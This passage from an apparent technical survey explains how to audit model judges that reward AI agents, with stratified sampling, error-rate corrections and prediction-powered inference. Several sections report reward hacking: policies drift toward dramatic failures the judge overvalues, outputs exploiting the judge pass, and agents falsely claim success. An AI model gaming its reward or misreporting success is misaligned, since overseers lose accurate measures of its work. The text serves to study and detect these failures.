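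Events can also be common in text because they matter. *What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) models a news outlet that serves its audience's interests. Without a report, people act on what they already expect. The outlet reports an event if the harm from acting on that expectation would outweigh the time it takes to follow the report. Its coverage would therefore not be proportional to how often events happen. In Los Angeles, for example, it would give a snowy day far more attention than a sunny one.

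They prove that the chance of a report then rises with a proper scoring rule, a measure of how badly a forecast did. The rule they use, for a forecast with cumulative distribution F and an outcome ω, is

S(F, ω) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ ω])² dx

where 1[x ≥ ω] is 1 if x is at least ω and 0 otherwise. If a camper expects a wolf on 5% of nights, a night with a wolf scores 0.95² = 0.9025 and a night without one scores 0.05² = 0.0025. The wolf is 19 times rarer but 361 times more newsworthy by this measure.

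Armona and colleagues compared the model with evening news on the three main American networks from 1968 to 2013. The model reproduced several patterns in reports on the stock market, unemployment, the weather and wars. For example, large stock movements got less coverage when the market was already volatile. Much of the networks' apparent preference for bad unemployment news over good disappeared once the researchers accounted for how surprising each number was. Some of the apparent preference for dramatic news may therefore be a reasonable response to surprise.

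Dividing by text frequency would remove this useful part of the signal along with the rest. Suppose on one trip in twenty a wolf enters the tent and kills the camper unless the camper fights back. On that trip, fighting is worth as much as surviving, so it would be a mistake to score it low because people write a lot about wolves. Motif's count would leave the first fight at 0.9, and BiMI would subtract very little because fights would rarely appear in the judge's input.

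But newsworthiness also differs from value, because it measures how much a reader gains from learning about an event, while a reward should measure how much the agent gains from an action. In the ten-turn trip, tending the fire a fourth time isn't newsworthy because everyone expects a camper to do it, yet the camper's survival depends on it.

The ratio inside PMI can measure something closer to value if it is calculated from outcomes instead of text. When the camper chooses by coin toss, it tends the fire on 50% of all turns, but on 55% of turns in trips it survives and 26% in trips that end in death. It fights on 45% and 74% of those turns, respectively. Dividing each action's share of turns in surviving trips by its overall share gives 1.10 for tending the fire and 0.90 for fighting. This correctly ranks tending the fire higher, without using any prior information about fires.

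This version needs true outcomes and varied behavior, and it still measures only association. If the camper looked at the stars only when the fire was already burning well, looking at the stars would also get a high ratio. Replacing single actions in a simulator would show that looking at the stars makes no difference.

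## Human audits of model scores against ground truth

Several of the remedies described so far require true outcomes for at least some attempts, for example to find a prerequisite missing from a list or to learn that the judge's ranking is backward. In an audit, people determine those outcomes for a sample of attempts and compare them with the model's scores.

Suppose a partly trained camper has made 10,000 trips. The judge reads all the captions from each trip and accepts 60% of the trips as successes, rejecting the rest. On 40% of the trips, the camper sleeps in a valley with unusually large wolves. The wolves' size doesn't affect survival, but it makes the captions more dramatic.

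### One round of an audit

1. Draw a sample of trips made by the current policy.
2. Have an auditor establish from the game's state records whether the camper survived, without showing the auditor the judge's verdict.
3. Compare the two, and count accepted deaths and rejected survivals separately.
4. Correct the reported success rate and, if possible, the reward.
5. Repeat once the policy has changed.

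Someone auditing a reward needs better evidence than the judge had. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labeled 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts, but they had exactly the same information as the judge, including a record of every change to the database. That design is right for testing whether a judge interprets its evidence as people would. But a reward auditor who sees only the captions will, like the judge, miss a fire that the captions don't mention.

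Seeing a model judge's verdict changes people's labels. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled 106 web trajectories, then saw the verdict and reasoning of a model judge called the Universal Verifier. They changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly always from success to failure. Agreement with the judge rose from 0.39 to 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures that the annotators had missed and the judge's output identified. Some annotators may also have deferred to the judge, and the labels alone can't distinguish these explanations. A designer can use the labels made before annotators see the verdict for the statistics, then settle disagreements with the state records.

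Annotators need a separate category for unclear cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) let annotators mark a result as ambiguous but counted every ambiguous case as agreement with the judge. This can only raise kappa, which the paper reports as between 0.84 and 0.92. It is safer to calculate the error rate twice, once counting ambiguous cases as agreement and once counting them as errors.

The labels also have to come from people or state records. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a test of code-quality judges in which people labeled 15 directories and a model calibrated on human labels labeled the other 39. A judge can agree with the model's labels because both make the same mistakes.

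### Which trips to sample

A simple random sample can miss the errors that matter most. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of trips, a random sample of 100 trips would have a 13% chance of including none of those errors. Training would still make them more common because they earn reward. The designer should therefore stratify the sample by dividing the trips into groups and sampling a set number from each.

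Auditors can group trips by score and by how dramatic the events are. High-scoring trips show what training will reinforce, and low-scoring trips are the only place to find successes the judge missed. Grouping by drama matters because a salience skew would give the judge different error rates on dramatic and routine trips. Each group needs enough cases to estimate its own error rate. The measure of drama should come from the state records, such as the size of the wolves, because a judge's opinion of what is dramatic may share the skew.

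Groups sampled at different rates need reweighting. If group h makes up a share W of all trips and has an error rate e among its n audited cases, the overall rate and its standard error are

error rate = Σ Wₕeₕ

standard error = √(Σ Wₕ² eₕ(1 − eₕ)/nₕ)

*CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for computer-using agents, follows much of this design. For each of 16 applications, annotators who couldn't see the scores labeled 30 trajectories the judge had accepted and 30 it had rejected. Of the 480 accepted trajectories, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Twenty-five of the 480 rejected trajectories (5.2%) were also full successes.

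That 5.2% is a share of the rejected trajectories, not of the successes. If the judge accepted only a fifth of all trajectories, it would reject about 17% of the successes. The researchers therefore reweighted their counts.

### What 100 audited trips can show

The table shows an invented audit of 100 trips. Its groups have the same proportions as the full set, so it needs no reweighting.

| Wolves | Survived, accepted | Survived, rejected | Died, accepted | Died, rejected |
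|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (40 trips) | 20 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Ordinary (60 trips) | 25 | 5 | 1 | 29 |
| All | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 |

The judge is wrong about 20 of the 100 trips, an error rate of 20%. The standard error of that rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 trips.

The judge accepts 14 of the 20 deaths among large wolves (70%) but only 1 of the 30 among ordinary ones (3%), a skew that the overall rate does not show. The standard error of this 67-point difference is about 11 points, so 50 audited deaths are enough to detect it but would not be enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

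These formulas assume that the trips are independent, but attempts at the same task or from the same training run often share errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in reviews of scientific papers by calculating intervals from repeated resampling of whole papers instead of single pairs of comments. An auditor of agents can resample whole tasks or training runs.

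### Correcting the reported success rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true successes it accepts, here 45/50 = 0.9. Its specificity is the share of true failures it rejects, here 35/50 = 0.7. If the true success rate is θ, the judge's acceptance rate p is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

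θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the camper, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, so the reported 60% becomes 50%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies the correction to model judges and derives confidence intervals for it. In simulations with the same sensitivity and specificity and 200 human labels, intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The paper also shows that the direction of the error depends on the agent's true success rate. This judge overestimates rates below 75% and underestimates rates above it, so it would understate an agent's improvement.

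The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the judge has scored a very large number of trips and the audit includes m₁ successes and m₀ failures, the variance is approximately

[(1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

where J, called Youden's J, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the camper, J is 0.6 and the standard error is 6.5 points. Ignoring the judge and using the survival rate of the 100 audited trips would give a standard error of only 5 points.

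Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the attempts succeed, which is the most favorable case, both must exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbot answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

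The formula can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. If the judge accepted only 20% of the camper's trips, the corrected rate would be −17%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the reported rate is below the false positive rate.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for failures in a deployed transaction agent. The judge found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it reported none. Scaling up the number of reported failures can't correct a count of zero, so only independent human labels could show how many failures that batch contained.

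### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the audit to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts that error from the judge's report on all trips:

θ = p(all trips) + average of (truth − verdict) over the audited trips

Truth and verdict are each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The camper survived 50 of the audited trips and the judge accepted 60, so truth minus verdict averages −0.10 and the estimate is again 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

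A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

θ = truth(audited) + λ × [p(all trips) − p(audited)]

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ for an audit with many unaudited trips is the covariance of truth and verdict divided by the variance of the verdict, here 0.15/0.24 = 0.625. If the judge had accepted 64% of all trips but 60% of the audited ones, the estimate from the audited sample alone would probably be slightly too low. The original method would raise it from 50% to 54%, and PPI++ to 52.5%.

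The table compares the methods for the camper, with 100 audited trips and a very large number of judged ones.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Audited trips alone | 5.0 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.4 points |
| PPI++ | 4.0 points |

With 100 human labels, PPI++ is about as precise as 160 human labels would be alone. The saving is useful but modest, because a judge that errs on a fifth of trips provides limited information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan and Gladen's correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

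*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models from judges' grades, with human-verified answers for 5% of cases. The rankings correlated with the true rankings at 0.77 on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 0.79 on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of this work assumes the auditor chooses cases without regard to earlier results. An auditor who finds one accepted death in the valley and then looks for more can't treat those cases as a random sample. Newer versions of the method allow such choices by accounting for how the auditor made them.

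### Correcting the reward itself

A corrected average tells the designer how well the camper is doing, but the camper still learns from the judge's verdict on each trip. The same formula can turn a verdict v, which is 1 or 0, into a reward:

r = (v + specificity − 1) / J

An accepted trip then earns 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and a rejected one −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. On average, the camper gets 1 for surviving and 0 for dying. However, because the correction uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every trip, it only rescales the verdict and shifts it by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. A death in the valley still earns more on average than a death elsewhere.

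Using separate error rates for each group removes that difference. Among large wolves, the sensitivity is 1 and the specificity is 0.3, so the reward is 1 for an accepted trip and −2.33 for a rejected one. The average reward for a death in this group was 0.7 with the raw verdict and is now 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2.33 = 0. Among ordinary wolves, the reward is 1.21 for an accepted trip and −0.04 for a rejected one, so the average is also 0 for a death and 1 for survival.

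This corrects the skew without changing the judge, but only for the features the designer used to form the groups. It also makes the reward noisier, and the specificity for large wolves is estimated from only 20 deaths. None of the studies in this section trained an agent on such a reward. Retraining the reward model on the audited trips is more common.

### How often judges and people disagree

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 trajectories of web agents and tested 12 model judges on them. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories each judge marked as successful were failures. A GPT-4o agent's success rate on visual web tasks was 35.9% by the experts' labels and 47.8% by a GPT-4o judge's.

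Environment rewards also need auditing, because the benchmarks' own rule-based checks undercounted successes. They put the same agent's success rate at 17.4%, and across all tasks they counted only 55.9% of the successes. One check rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had put the park's name in a full sentence.

A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart but never paid, and the judge wrongly described the purchase as complete. Lù and colleagues attribute the error to missed details in the instruction, though the judge seems to have credited the distinctive part of the task and overlooked a routine final step. They also found judges that accepted an agent's false claim of success.

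Rosset and colleagues compared judges on 140 trajectories labeled by their own experts and on the 106 labeled by outside annotators. They tested two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with the judges' original models and with the newer GPT-5.2. In the table, the number before each slash is for the experts' set and the number after it is for the outside annotators' set.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
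|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The newer model made both older judges stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier, which selects the most relevant screenshots for each checklist item, accepted the fewest failures. The outside set is the fairer test because the researchers used the experts' set to compare versions of their verifier.

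Results vary widely across other recent audits. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 phone trajectories and found accuracy between 76% and 91%. In *iPrefBench* (2026), also about phone agents, a judge with written criteria agreed with annotators on 97 of 100 trajectories. In *OSReward* (2026), 88% of judges' errors on one desktop benchmark were false positives. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57% for tasks longer than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots didn't show enough to confirm everything the agent was supposed to have done.

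The type of error also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues looked at trajectories that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such trajectories were successes that had been rejected, while with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that had been accepted. In *iOSWorld* (2026), one judge disagreed with people on single criteria 148 times, and was too lenient in 79 of those cases and too strict in 69. A second judge was too lenient 188 times. A designer therefore can't reuse error rates measured for a different judge.

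In *EVIDENT* (2026), people and judges rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task, but disagreed more often about whether it had found evidence for its answer.

These studies show that judges make many errors, often in the agent's favor. None of the studies grouped trajectories by how dramatic they were, so they don't show how many of those errors come from salience skew.

### Forty robot trajectories

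*VLAW*, the robotics paper whose judge was too optimistic, shows what a very small audit can do. Its robot arm stacked blocks, opened books, erased marks, scooped snacks and drew circles. The researchers trained a video model to predict the results of the robot's actions, used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per type of task in each round, and trained the robot on the attempts a judge accepted. The judge was a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model they had fine-tuned on real attempts with human success labels.

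They labeled 40 trajectories by hand and compared two ways of reading the judge's answer.

| Rule for accepting | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge answers "yes" | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

With the plain answer, the judge accepted 23 of the 40 trajectories (57.5%), close to the true success rate of 55%. But it misjudged 15 of the 40, rejecting seven successes and accepting eight failures. These errors nearly canceled out, so a designer who compared only the success rates would have concluded that the judge was accurate.

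The threshold reduced accepted failures from 8 to 2 and raised precision from 65% to 83%. It also rejected more than half of the successes, so the reported success rate fell to 30% and overall accuracy barely changed, from 25 correct verdicts to 26. The threshold is therefore a poor way to measure success, but it is reasonable for choosing training examples because the researchers could generate more imagined attempts to replace the rejected successes.

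Forty labels leave a lot of uncertainty. With 2 accepted failures out of 18, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 3% to 33%. If the researchers chose the threshold on these same trajectories, the result also overstates how well the threshold works. BiMI sets its threshold from trajectories known to be correct, which can't be used to measure how many failures the threshold accepts.

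The robot's average success rate rose from 46% to 87% over two rounds, compared with 75% for training on real successes alone. That gain reflects the imagined data as a whole. The threshold's separate effect is unknown because the researchers did not train a robot without it.

### Why an audit expires

An audit measures the judge's errors on the camper's current trips. Training then moves the camper toward whatever the judge overvalues, so the errors become more common. Even weak selection has this effect. Suppose a camper chooses between fighting and sitting at the fire by coin toss, and the original judge gives 0.9 for each fight and 0.1 for each turn at the fire. If we keep the highest-scoring of several trips, it tends to have more fights than the camper's average trip.

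| Trips to choose from | Average score of the chosen trip | Chance that the camper survived it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 69% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 47% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 15% |

The score rises steadily while survival falls sharply. An audit of the unselected trips would have found a high survival rate and could have made the reward look safe.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grows along predictable curves as optimization gets stronger. Researchers call this reward overoptimization. The survey also describes an analysis in which retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed overoptimization, but helped less each time. Using several reward models together reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it, according to *Scaling Large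 Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

Recent experiments show similar effects with model judges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a test by Wahi on 47 contract-analysis cases, in which outputs that exploited the judge always passed, while ordinary outputs passed 68.1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with four rewards. Its best success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6% with a rule-based checker, 45.4% with a judge that was 92.2% accurate, and 42.6% and 39.9% with two judges that were both 88.8% accurate. The judge that led to the 42.6% rate had higher precision than the other (93.7% against 80.2%), which suggests that accepting failures does more harm than rejecting successes. However, the agents trained with these two judges tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The rule-based checker also measured the final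 results, which gave the agent trained on it an advantage.

An outdated audit can make a correction misleading. Suppose the judge's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 76% after more training. With the old sensitivity and specificity, Rogan and Gladen's correction gives a survival rate of 77%. That would be right if the camper had become better at surviving and the judge's error rates had stayed the same. Lee and colleagues show that this correction stays valid under such a change, but prediction-powered inference with the old audit does not. In this example, prediction-powered inference would give 66%.

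But the camper might instead have learned to always sleep in the valley, where the judge accepts most deaths, and now survive only 20% of the time. The judge would then accept all the survivals and 70% of the deaths, which is again 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. The two campers have identical reports, so only a new audit can reliably tell them apart.

The old audit's separate rates for large wolves give the right answer, (0.76 + 0.3 − 1)/0.3 = 20%, but they are based on 20 deaths, so the standard error is about 27 points. This estimate is good enough to justify a new audit but not to replace one. If the camper had learned a new behavior that fit neither group, the old rates would not help.

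*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the same problem when one calibration is used for two models. Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.38 for one and only 0.09 for the other. Any mismatch between the models' error rates is divided by J, so a weak judge magnifies it. Here, a shared calibration led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. An agent before and after training can differ as much as two models, so Fiedler's advice to check J separately for each model also makes sense for each stage of training.

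### Auditors who also prefer the wolves

Human auditors may also remember the wolf and forget the firewood, since judges learn from text that people wrote. Suppose the auditors watch videos of the camper's trips instead of reading the state records, and they wrongly pass 12 of the 15 trips that the judge accepted even though the camper died. The judge's measured error rate falls from 20% to 8%, although the judge has not improved. High agreement can therefore mean that the auditors and the judge share a bias.

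Human labels of trajectories are far from perfect. When more than one person labeled the same trajectory, they agreed 88% of the time in the phone audit by Wang and colleagues and 89% in the web audit by Lù and colleagues. Rosset and colleagues used their own guidelines to recheck 30 trajectories that the experts of *AgentRewardBench* had labeled successful, and judged 8 to be failures. Different standards explain part of this disagreement, but the annotators who changed their labels after reading the verifier's reasons had also mostly been too generous.

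As a precaution, auditors can record the number of logs and the state of the fire before they read any captions. They can use a checklist as the audit form so that they answer the same routine questions about every trip. Two people can also label part of the sample independently, but this is less useful if both rely on the same exciting video, because they will tend to make the same errors.

### Cost and timing

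If an auditor needs ten minutes per trip, 100 trips take about 17 hours, or twice that in total if two auditors each review every trip. State records can reduce the time per trip to seconds. If a program can read the outcome of every trip, humans only need to audit what the program can't check.

*TRUER* (2026) is an example of continuous auditing against known answers. The system trains a language model on mathematics problems, using a reward that at first treats the most common answer as correct. The researchers checked the rewards in all 90 training updates. Among 92,160 responses, a correction step reduced false positives from 4,012 to 1,081 but raised false negatives from 1,088 to 2,284. The researchers could count these errors only because they had the true answers, which the reward did not use.

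When labels are expensive, the designer should audit each time the average model score has risen by a set amount since the last audit, rather than after a fixed number of days, because the policy may change more in the first hour than in the following week. In the coin-toss example, survival fell from 83% to 47% while the average score rose only from 5.0 to 6.3. The designer should also audit after any change to the judge, its prompt or the captions, and whenever the mix of events shifts, for example when the camper starts spending every night in the valley. The clearest warning is a score that rises while the environment reward stays flat.

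*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the share of failures that a judge passes as a direct measure of how far the judge has drifted toward rewarding form over outcome. Tracking this share across audits is more useful than tracking overall agreement, because training reinforces the failures that the judge passes.

However, small audits detect only large changes. If the error rate rises from 20% to 40%, two audits of 100 trips each will usually show it. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% four times out of five takes about 290 trips per audit. A designer who can check only 100 trips per audit should choose mostly high-scoring, dramatic ones and include some others. The designer should also save a copy of the policy at each audit so that training can return to the last version that passed.
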